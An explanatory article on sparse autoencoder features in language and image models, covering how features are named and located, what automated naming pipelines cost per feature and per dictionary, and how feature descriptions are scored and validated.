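# Naming and Locating Sparse Autoencoder Features at Low Cost

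## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does it mean to name or locate one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts, called features, drawn from a long list. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a famous bridge, a programming error or a kind of animal. Researchers use features to see what a model is processing and to change what it produces. For both, they need to know which features correspond to which concepts, but training an SAE yields only numbered features without descriptions. Someone has to work out what a given feature is about, or which features relate to a given concept, such as horses, and the usual ways of doing so are expensive.

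### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Image generators compute similar lists for patches of the picture. The obvious way to interpret such a list is to take one number at a time, each belonging to a single unit of the network (a neuron), and find what makes it rise or fall.

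Interpreting single neurons works badly because most of them respond to several unrelated things, a problem known as polysemanticity, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features by hand in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They found the neurons much harder to interpret because a typical neuron became active in several unrelated contexts. Most features also didn't correspond closely to any single neuron. In a random sample, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

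The usual explanation is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, or a particular pattern across the whole list of numbers. On this account, the network has to represent far more concepts than the list has numbers, so it uses directions that are almost perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Each neuron then takes part in many directions. Templeton and colleagues build on this explanation but concede that it has not had much testing.

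### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE tries to undo the packing. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, it consists of two equations:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, so multiplying it by x gives one score per feature, and b_enc shifts each score up or down. The function σ then sets low scores to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google's public collection of SAEs, describes three common choices for σ. ReLU zeroes every negative score, TopK keeps only the K largest, and JumpReLU zeroes any score below a threshold learned separately for each feature. The result, a, lists how active each feature is. The decoder multiplies each column of W_dec by its feature's activation and adds everything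 up, which gives x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both matrices so that x̂ stays close to x while a has very few nonzero entries.

In a toy example, the activation is x = (2, 2.2, 1), and the SAE has five features, with ReLU as σ and b_dec set to zero.

| Feature | Encoder row | Bias | Score | Activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
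| 2 | (−1, 1, −1) | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 1, 0) | −2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 5 | (−1, 1, 1) | −2 | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 1, 1) |

The score for feature 4, for example, is 2 + 2.2 − 2 = 2.2. Only features 3 and 4 are active, so the decoder adds 1 × (0, 0, 1) to 2.2 × (1, 1, 0), which gives x̂ = (2.2, 2.2, 1). This matches x except that the first number is 0.2 too high. Real SAEs leave larger errors.

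The toy example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. The second number of x goes up whenever feature 2, 4 or 5 is active. If those features stood for cooking, bridges and contract law, someone watching only that neuron would see it react to three unrelated topics.

### Features and dictionaries

A feature is one of the SAE's learned units. Feature i has an activation a_i on every input and a fixed decoder direction, the i-th column of W_dec, which is the vector it adds to the model's activation when it is active. The full set of features in one SAE is its dictionary. Some papers, including the one on Gemma Scope 2, use "latent" instead of "feature" to distinguish the SAE's units from any concepts the model itself may use.

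Dictionaries range from thousands of features to tens of millions. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, uses 5,120 features per SAE for SDXL-Turbo, an image generator. For Google's Gemma 3 language models, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses dictionaries of 16,384 features, while Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, use dictionaries of about 262,000. The largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 features for a single layer. Even in that dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

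Some entries in a dictionary are unusable because they are dead, meaning they never activate on the texts or images used to study them. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in their dictionary of one million, 35% in the one with four million, and 65% in the largest, which still had roughly 12 million live features. The label depends on the sample, since a feature for something very rare could stay at zero over 10 million tokens but activate in a sample of a billion.

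### Two different tasks

Naming a feature means describing its concept. Templeton and colleagues ranked texts by how strongly they activated feature 31,164,353 of their largest dictionary. Nearly all the highest-ranked texts, called the feature's top-activating examples, mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers named the feature after the bridge.

Locating means starting from a chosen concept and finding the features that represent it. Baker, for instance, tries to find which of the 5,120 features represent horses in SDXL-Turbo, in order to remove a horse from a picture that would otherwise contain one. Baker writes naming as feature → concept and locating as concept → feature. Meng and colleagues call them bottom-up interpretation and top-down localization.

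Even if every feature has been described, searching the descriptions for a concept can fail because the dictionary may not contain a feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. For each concept, they ran a prompt containing it through the model and took the five features most active on the last token. A language model then described those features, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The 60% is a rough figure, because this method would miss a borough whose feature ranked sixth or was poorly described.

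I would not put the whole gap down to the search, though.

Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the same team found that a dictionary tends to have a dedicated feature for a concept only if the concept is common enough in the training text. The threshold frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion live features. A combination of features can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City, but searching the feature names for "New York City" would find neither.

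Locating features does not name them either. A search that starts from horses returns the numbers of features whose activations separate horse from background, but it does not show what else activates them. Baker's procedure can return up to 64 features for one object, with no guarantee that a person could make sense of any of them on its own. Templeton and colleagues had a related problem with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a concept. For a few concepts, they built a probe direction by subtracting the activation on examples without the concept from the activation on examples with it. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated it most. This is indirect evidence, since the directions were not SAE features and came from very few examples, but it suggests that a direction can be built to represent a concept and still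 be hard to describe.

Whether a user needs to name features or locate them depends on the goal. Someone exploring what a model represents, without a particular concept in mind, needs names, because locating finds only concepts that a person thought to look for. To remove the concept of horses from a model, a user needs to find the right features but doesn't need descriptions of them.

### Editing: steering and ablation

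Editing means changing a model's output by acting on its features. Steering inserts or strengthens a concept. Arad and colleagues do it by raising the activation of the chosen feature i:

ã_i = a_i + s · a_max

Here a_max is the largest activation of any feature on that input, and s is a steering factor that the user picks. Templeton and colleagues instead clamp the feature, which means that they fix its activation at a set value, often several times the highest value they had observed for it. Ablation removes a concept by switching the feature off:

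ã_i = 0

Either way the other features keep their activations, and the change goes back into the model along the feature's decoder direction d_i:

x′ = x + (ã_i − a_i) d_i

Written this way, the edit keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, as do the edits by Baker and by Templeton and colleagues. Arad and colleagues instead replace x with the decoder's output, which discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The discarded part can be large. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be in the error.

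In the toy case, ablating feature 4 subtracts 2.2 × (1, 1, 0) and leaves (−0.2, 0, 1). Steering feature 2 with s = 1 adds 2.2 × (0, 1, 0) and gives (2, 4.4, 1). Running this steered activation through the encoder again turns feature 2 on, as intended, but also doubles feature 4 to 4.4 and raises feature 5 from 0 to 1.4. This happens because the features' directions overlap, so adding one also changes the activations of others. Directions in a real model should overlap far less than these five do in three dimensions, but steering can still cause side effects there for the same reason.

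A reliable edit therefore has to make the concept appear or disappear while preserving unrelated content and keeping the text or image coherent. Steering strength alone can determine whether an edit succeeds. Arad and colleagues steered a Gemma 2 model with a feature that promotes the word "hair", starting from the words "She saw a". At low strength nothing happened, at a well-chosen strength the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it just repeated "hair". A different feature, active on the word "primary", never gave a useful result at any of the strengths they show, because a feature's effect on the output can differ from what activates it. Strength also mattered when features were clamped in Claude 3 Sonnet. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge, while values around a hundred times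 the maximum typically produced nonsense.

Removal has to be judged on several requirements together, because each is easy to meet if one ignores the rest. Baker points out that replacing a picture with noise always removes the horse, and that leaving every picture alone preserves all the other content. Baker's main score for removal is therefore the average of two shares: the target images in which a classifier no longer recognises the object, and the other images in which it still recognises the right one. Separate measures track whether the artistic style survives and how far the edited images as a group differ from the unedited ones. Baker measures removal on generated images because later parts of the image generator, or the text prompt itself, can bring back a concept that was removed at one point in the network. Besides switching the selected features off, as plain ablation does, the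 method can give them negative activations, which push them in the opposite direction.

### What naming and locating cost

Part of the cost is data. Naming usually needs a large collection of texts or images to search for examples for each feature, and locating needs examples that a person or program has labelled as containing the concept or not.

Naming or locating a feature also takes computation, which is convenient to measure in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Counting FLOPs makes methods comparable across machines, although the time and electricity each FLOP takes depend on the hardware. According to Baker, some existing methods for image models need quadrillions of FLOPs to find the features for one concept.

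Most naming procedures also require paid calls to language models, which write the descriptions. At one call per feature, naming every feature takes 16,384 calls for a smaller dictionary and 262,000 for a larger one. That covers one SAE at one place in one model, and Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs at three places in every layer. Meng and colleagues stress that each new SAE requires repeating the whole procedure, from the pass over the text collection to the summaries.

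A method can often use less of one of these resources by using more of another. Baker, for example, runs a segmentation model to outline the object in each picture, which takes more computation but requires no person to label the images.

Researchers disagree about how much compute it takes to locate features. Templeton and colleagues reported that, once the SAE exists, finding relevant features is fast and takes little compute, with one or a few well-chosen prompts usually enough. Baker says the existing methods take a lot of compute. Much of the difference probably comes from when the search is considered finished. Templeton and colleagues wanted features that visibly changed the model's behaviour in a handful of demonstrations, whereas the methods Baker describes keep generating and scoring images, or training on them, until they have selected both the features and the strength of the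 edit.

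## How are features usually named, and what does it cost?

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting texts on which it is active and asking a language model, called the explainer, what they have in common. A person can read the texts instead, as Templeton and colleagues did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But at one minute per feature, naming everything in their largest dictionary would take one person more than 60 years without a break. Researchers therefore use an explainer and pay for every input and output token.

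### From neurons to millions of features

Automated naming began with single neurons. In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. They gave GPT-4 texts on which a neuron was active and asked for a short explanation. To test the explanation, they had GPT-4 use it alone to predict the neuron's activations on other texts, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Later that year Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to SAE features and included examples from the whole range of activation strengths, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the strongest.

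Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned this into an open-source pipeline for whole dictionaries. The team, mostly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, first released the work in October 2024. They saved compute mainly by changing how descriptions are scored, because the method of Bills and colleagues needed too much compute to run on more than a few examples per feature. Many later projects use the pipeline or a close variant.

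### The pipeline step by step

The pipeline starts by recording which features are active on each token of a large collection of text, and how strongly. Paulo and colleagues ran the models over 10 million tokens, in passages of 256. In their SAEs, fewer than 60 features are active on each token, so the record has at most 600 million entries and takes up several gigabytes. A full table covering every token and feature would have 1.3 trillion entries for a dictionary of 131,000 features.

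Even with 10 million tokens of text in short passages, 15% of the features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never activated, so the pipeline had no examples from which to name them. About another 15% activated no more than 200 times. The choice of text caused much of this. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of the features never activated. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1% even with short passages.

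The choice of examples also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature and compared several ways of picking them. Descriptions based only on the top-activating examples were short and specific but missed many of the weaker activations. Examples drawn at random from all the texts that activate a feature gave descriptions that covered more of its behaviour. Taking equal numbers of examples from each tenth of the activation range sometimes made the description too broad to mean anything.

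There is no standard method, however. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) named features of MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They got better results from the top tenth of a feature's activations, combined with an equal number of examples that didn't activate it. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their descriptions, uses only the five top-activating sentences.

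The explainer then gets the examples, with the active tokens marked and the strength of each activation listed after the passage, and instructions to describe the pattern concisely. For one feature, the examples included phrases about returning, circling back and retreating, and the explainer described it as active on prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, as the explainer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more expensive model, did not score much higher, although they had not tuned the prompt for it. Asking the explainer to reason step by step first added a lot of computation without a significant gain in quality. The short passages hide any pattern that stretches over more than 32 tokens.

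The last step is to score the description, usually by testing whether another language model can use it to predict which unseen texts activate the feature. Scoring needs its own examples. For each feature of MAIRA-2, Bouzid and colleagues used 50 examples to write the description and 200 more to score it. They drew these examples from 500,000 samples, each containing the model's activation at one token and the token's context, and named 16,299 of the 16,384 features.

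Images complicate the procedure. MAIRA-2 works from both X-rays and text, but Bouzid and colleagues gave the explainer only the text because other researchers had questioned how reliably general-purpose GPT-4 models understand chest X-rays. Without the X-ray, a feature that tracks something visible in the image but absent from the text would be hard to name correctly.

Image features can also get labels without a language model. Tinaz and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, use vision models to recognise and outline the objects in generated pictures. They then match each feature to the objects whose outlines overlap the area where the feature is active. The vision models process each picture only once, however many features the dictionary has. This matching works much better for objects with clear outlines than for a style or a mood.

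### The price of one name

Writing a description costs very little. Paulo and colleagues put the price of describing a million features with Llama 3.1 70B at $200, or $0.0002 each. This seems low compared with their scoring prices, which work out to about 34 cents per million tokens. Each feature needs forty passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens, so at that rate the example text for a million features would cost about $435, before adding any instructions. A cheaper provider could explain the difference, and even $435 is less than a twentieth of a cent per feature.

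Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) separately found a similar price in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, where they named 26 features with GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model. A description written in a single call took 727 tokens and 7.4 seconds on average, and cost $0.0002.

Scoring descriptions costs far more than writing them because the scorer has to process many more examples. With 100 examples per feature, the cheaper of the two main tests that Paulo and colleagues recommend uses about 17,000 input tokens per feature and costs $588 per 100,000 features on Llama 70B, almost 30 times their price for writing the descriptions. The older method of predicting the activation on each token costs $3,600 if one call can cover a whole text. Providers of the leading closed models don't expose the probabilities required for this, so their customers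 have to predict each token's activation separately, which costs $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scoring with a small model that only measures how similar the description is to the texts costs about $50.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) estimates that explaining and evaluating a feature costs $0.0235 in total. Its features come from cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs in which a feature can write to several layers, but the naming works the same way. The explanation takes about 4,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens on GPT-5.2. The evaluation takes 22,650 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens on the cheaper GPT-5 mini. Evaluation accounts for 86% of the tokens, and a description alone would cost less than $0.0235.

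Money can also be spent on improving the description. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built InterpAgent, which starts with a description, writes texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature, runs them through the model and revises the description based on the results. Four rounds took 13 calls, about 17,000 tokens and almost three minutes per feature. The cost was $0.0061, which they report as 34 times that of the single call.

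There is little sign that a typical revision improves on the original description. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the revising, a refined description ranked first for 79% of the features and the original for 21%. But each original was competing against up to four refined versions, and if all five were equally good, the original would come first only 20% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the model used for the cost figures, the original came first for about 37% of the features, more often than the version from any single round. Picking the best of five candidates may still be better than accepting the first one, provided the scores used to pick are reliable.

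### The price of a whole dictionary

The larger dictionaries for Gemma 3 have 262,144 features. Multiplying each price by that number gives the following totals.

| Procedure | Model called | Price per feature | 262,144 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description (Paulo and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0002 | $52 |
| One description (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $52 |
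| Four rounds of refinement (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $1,600 |
| One description and two scores (Paulo and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0128 | $3,400 |
| One description and evaluation (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | $0.0235 | $6,200 |
| Four rounds of refinement, projected (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | GPT-5.4 | $0.124 | $32,600 |

Naming the features in the same dictionary can thus cost as little as a restaurant meal or as much as a car. Most of the difference comes from how thoroughly someone tests the descriptions and which model they use, since the descriptions alone cost about $50 either way.

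The last row is the least certain because Marin-Llobet and Ferrando calculated it from list prices and an assumed number of tokens per call. The same calculation gives $0.0019 per feature for GPT-4o mini, less than a third of the $0.0061 they measured. If the projection for GPT-5.4 is too low by a similar factor, the true total would be above $100,000.

Refining 262,144 features one after another at 176 seconds each would take almost a year and a half, compared with about three weeks for single descriptions. Running many calls in parallel shortens both times, up to the provider's limit.

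Naming costs grow quickly when a model has an SAE in every layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) studies Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model by current standards, using SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer, or roughly two million in total. Naming them all would cost about eight times the totals in the table, from around $420 for bare descriptions to $49,000 at Chen and colleagues' price. Andrylie and colleagues avoided most of this cost by first selecting 540 features that were specific to one language and naming only those.

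Feature names don't carry over to a new SAE, even one trained on the same model and layer, because feature 500 in one SAE is generally unrelated to feature 500 in another.

### What the prices leave out

All these prices assume that the examples already exist. Collecting them requires running the studied model and its SAE over the text collection, which takes computing hardware but no API calls. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the computation needed for the amount of text that Neuronpedia uses, 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, and compares it with that of two methods that need no search for examples. One, vocabulary projection, multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The other amplifies the feature on a few prompts and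 records which output tokens change most.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Vocabulary projection | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Amplifying the feature | 9.9 × 10¹³ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The figures are FLOPs for all the features in all of the model's MLP layers. These features are single neurons, so running the model already gives their activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say SAE features would take roughly ten times as much computation with every method.

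By these numbers, the two alternatives need about 100 to 400 times less computation than the search for examples. The saving from vocabulary projection is plausible but somewhat overstated, because the estimate for the search assumes six FLOPs per parameter for each token. That is the usual rule for training a model, while running one takes about two. Even after correcting for this, projection needs far less computation than the search.

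The saving from amplification is much harder to accept. The method uses 32 prompts of 32 tokens, or 1,024 tokens, and the total in the table covers only about eight runs of that set. But each feature needs its own run, because the method tests what changes when that feature is amplified. The search for examples runs 3.2 million tokens through the model once for all features. At one run per feature, amplification would process more tokens than the search after about 3,100 features, far fewer than most dictionaries contain.

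The comparison also leaves out the explainer, which all three methods call once per feature. In the setup of Paulo and colleagues, the pass over the text runs 10 million tokens through a 9-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter explainer then processes at least 1,280 tokens for each feature. If computation per token is proportional to model size, the explainer uses more computation than the pass after about 1,000 features. For a full dictionary of 262,144 features, it would use about 260 times as much.

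Naming a single feature with this method requires searching the same 10 million tokens as naming all of them, so the search matters most to someone who wants only a few names. It also becomes important for a full dictionary if the text collection is very large. Gur-Arieh and colleagues calculate that with The Pile, a collection close in scale to what large models train on, the gap between the search and the two alternatives would grow to seven or eight orders of magnitude.

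Naming a feature can require access to the model's training text, as well as money and compute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that when a company keeps that text private, it can be nearly impossible for outsiders to find examples for a feature that responds to something only it contains.

### Who finds it expensive?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call the cost of naming negligible, while Chen and colleagues say that explaining every feature is infeasible. Their prices per feature are not far apart, at $0.0061 and $0.0235, but they have different numbers of features in mind. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando base their claim on a sweep of 1,000 features that cost about $6. Chen and colleagues want to explain how a model handles whole sets of prompts. An average prompt in their experiments activates features 4,188 times in Llama 3.2 1B and 5,190 times in Gemma 2 2B, so interpreting everything active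 on one prompt would cost about $98 for Llama or $122 for Gemma. Selecting the 100 most relevant activations first reduces that to at most $2.35.

"Infeasible" is still too strong for a single dictionary, since many research groups can afford a few thousand dollars, and descriptions alone cost less than a textbook. Many users don't have to pay anything, because Paulo and colleagues published their descriptions for several SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Neuronpedia offers descriptions for other public models. Someone who works with one of these SAEs can look up a feature, but the description may not have been checked carefully.

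The cost of naming features is a barrier for groups that train SAEs on their own models, because they can't reuse anyone else's names. Bouzid and colleagues tested four dictionary sizes for MAIRA-2 and found that the largest, with 65,536 features, reconstructed the model's activations best. They chose 16,384 features instead, partly because the naming pipeline needs so many API calls. Cost also influenced how many of those features they named.

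They also got few good names. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5, only 288 of the 16,384 features (about one in 57) had a well-supported description, scoring above 0.75, while 7,500 scored below 0.5. A group in this position pays to write and test all the descriptions to find the few it can use, so each good name costs far more than the price per feature.

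## How is a feature's name checked?

Researchers check a feature's name by testing whether the name alone is enough to predict how the feature behaves. Another language model, called the scorer, nearly always makes the predictions. If the name is "horses", the scorer should be able to pick out the texts that activate the feature, or recognise text a model writes when the feature is amplified.

The score therefore depends on more than the name. It can be low because the explainer described the feature badly, the feature responds to several unrelated things, the scorer made mistakes, or the test texts were a poor sample.

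The result also depends on whether the test checks what activates the feature or how the feature affects the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Trade wars and bidding wars connect the two topics. The name "business competition" would describe what activates this feature well, but it would mislead anyone using it to predict the effect of steering.

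### Predicting when a feature is active

Bills and colleagues used simulation scoring for the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer guesses the feature's activation on every token of a text, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. According to a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

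Paulo and colleagues object that simulation concentrates on texts that activate the feature, which make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for an SAE feature. Since such a feature is nearly always zero, they argue that a good description should above all separate the texts that activate it from those that don't.

Detection scoring tests whether a feature's description predicts which texts activate the feature. The scorer reads the description and a set of texts, some that activate the feature and some that don't, and answers yes or no for each. For example, the description might be "horses" and the set might have ten texts of each kind.

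| | Scorer answers yes | Scorer answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active (10 texts) | 6 | 4 |
| Feature not active (10 texts) | 1 | 9 |

Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct, 6 out of 7, or 86%. Recall is the share of activating texts that the scorer found, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating texts (60%) and on non-activating texts (90%), which is 75%. Guessing would give 50%. The four missed texts might be about donkeys, in which case the label "horses" is too narrow. The label "animals" might match all ten activating texts but also wrongly match three more texts, about dogs. Recall would then rise to 100%, and precision would fall to 10 out of 14, or 71%.

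Testing on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the feature makes precision much higher than it would be in ordinary text. If the feature were active on one passage in a thousand, then 10,000 passages would contain ten that activate it. At the same success rates, the scorer would correctly flag six of them and wrongly flag 999 others, so precision would be 0.6%. A description that passes a detection test easily can therefore still be a poor way to search a large collection.

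Fuzzing works like detection but on individual tokens. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. A description that gets the tokens right but not the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is a reason to run both. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against texts. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection, and only 0.32 with a similarity score from a small model, which takes much less compute.

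However, a scorer may be able to solve a fuzzing test without using the description. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. Neuronpedia had cut most of the activating texts so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

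The 0.979 is somewhat uncertain because the runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Xupeng Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. The rule still scored 0.880 when the marks on the non-activating texts were placed at random instead. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it when it gave the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases for each scorer. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that uses no information about the feature can score higher.

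A simple safeguard is to repeat the test with descriptions from other features. Xupeng Chen did this for simulation, using texts cut at random positions and the commercial model Jev as the scorer. The correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so nearly all of the score in that test depended on having the right description.

### The input test and the output test

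Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a description on newly written text. In their input test, a language model is given only the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers run all ten through the studied model and record the feature's highest activation on any token in each sentence. The description passes if the average of these values is higher for the first five sentences than for the other five. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same procedure and the same number of sentences.

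This test is easy to pass. If four of the five sentences written to activate the feature leave it at zero and one brings it to 3, the average is 0.6, which is enough to pass if the other five sentences all score zero. The test also can't reveal that a description is too narrow. "Horses" would pass for a feature that responds to every animal, because the language model would write sentences about horses and not about dogs. Detection can catch this mistake because it uses texts already known to activate the feature, which can include other animals.

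In the output test, the studied model receives three open-ended prompts such as "I think" and writes up to 25 tokens for each while the feature is amplified at four strengths, which makes 12 texts. Two other features, chosen at random, go through the same process, with the strengths adjusted so that each feature changes the model's predictions by a comparable amount. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then reads the description and all three sets of texts and picks the set that fits, which guessing would get right one time in three.

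Using descriptions based on top-activating examples, the judge picked the right set for 49% of the features in one group of Gemma 2 SAEs. If the judge guessed whenever it couldn't recognise the right set, it recognised the set for about a quarter of the features, and its other correct picks were lucky guesses.

An accurate description can fail this test. A feature with little effect on the output will fail under any description, and one that promotes talk of war only in business contexts may have no visible effect after "I think". A vague description may pass, because the two competing sets come from unrelated features. A feature can also pass when the text it produces is useless, since the judge can match text that repeats "hair" over and over to a hair feature.

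Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues proposed, gives a number instead of a pass or fail. The studied model continues a set of prompts once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer model then reads each continuation and calculates how probable the description is, given that text. The score is

S = average of [log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

where z is the description, i a continuation written with the feature amplified and g a normal one. If the description's log-probability is −20 after the normal text and −17 after the amplified text, that pair contributes 3. Scores are comparable only at equal steering strength, because a strong enough push makes any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe.

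To check the method, they tested it against random baselines and found that a trained SAE scored higher than a randomly initialised one, and real descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones. They also found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and fuzzing scores. One of their Gemma 2 9B features makes the model write words related to reputation, but there is no simple description of what activates it, and it scores only 0.6 on detection. Discarding features with low detection scores will therefore remove some that are useful for steering.

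### Bad description or bad feature?

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to work out where a feature and its description don't match. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reimplements these measures and explains how they work.

- Clarity tests whether a language model can use the description to write texts that activate the feature more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness tests whether existing texts that match the description activate the feature.
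- Purity tests whether the texts that activate the feature most are the ones that match the description.
- Faithfulness tests whether the concept appears in the model's output when the feature is amplified.

For responsiveness and purity, a language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matches the description, and texts rated 1 are left out as ambiguous.

Suppose a feature that responds to both horses and contract law is described as "horses". Clarity and responsiveness would be high because texts about horses activate it, but purity would be low because contracts also activate it. If the feature responded only to racehorses, purity would be high and responsiveness low, since most texts about horses would not activate it. If the description were "cooking", all three scores would be low, even if the feature had a clear meaning.

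The four scores can't always distinguish a poor description from a feature that mixes unrelated concepts. A feature for animals in general, if described as "horses", would show the same pattern of scores as the mixture of horses and contracts, but a better description would solve the problem only for the animal feature. *FADE* found that descriptions improve with a more capable explainer and with more examples in its prompt, so it is often worth generating a second description when a score is low.

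EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) judges a feature without using any description of it. In intruder detection, a person or language model sees several texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. This is easy if the activating texts have something obvious in common. Example embedding scoring, a variant that takes less compute, uses a small model to measure whether the activating texts are more similar to each other than to other texts.

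Across 56 features, scores from intruder detection by a language model had a correlation of 0.59 with ordinary detection scores. This agreement is far from perfect, as one would expect if detection also depends on the quality of the description. A high intruder score shows that a feature is worth naming, but it doesn't supply or check the name. Leaving the other features unnamed could save money.

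### How much of a score comes from the setup?

Even with a fixed test, scores can change with details unrelated to the SAE. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored roughly 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used four text collections, five random draws of example texts, two explainer models and three paraphrases of each description. For comparison, they also tried three types of SAE. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

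The table gives the percentage of the variance due to each choice, for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Test | Text collection | Draw of examples | Explainer | Wording | Type of SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

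Each row adds up to about 100% without counting the differences between features. The percentages are therefore shares of only the variation that these five choices cause, and don't show how large that variation is compared with the real differences between features. Some of the text collection's effect is also legitimate, because a feature for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia.

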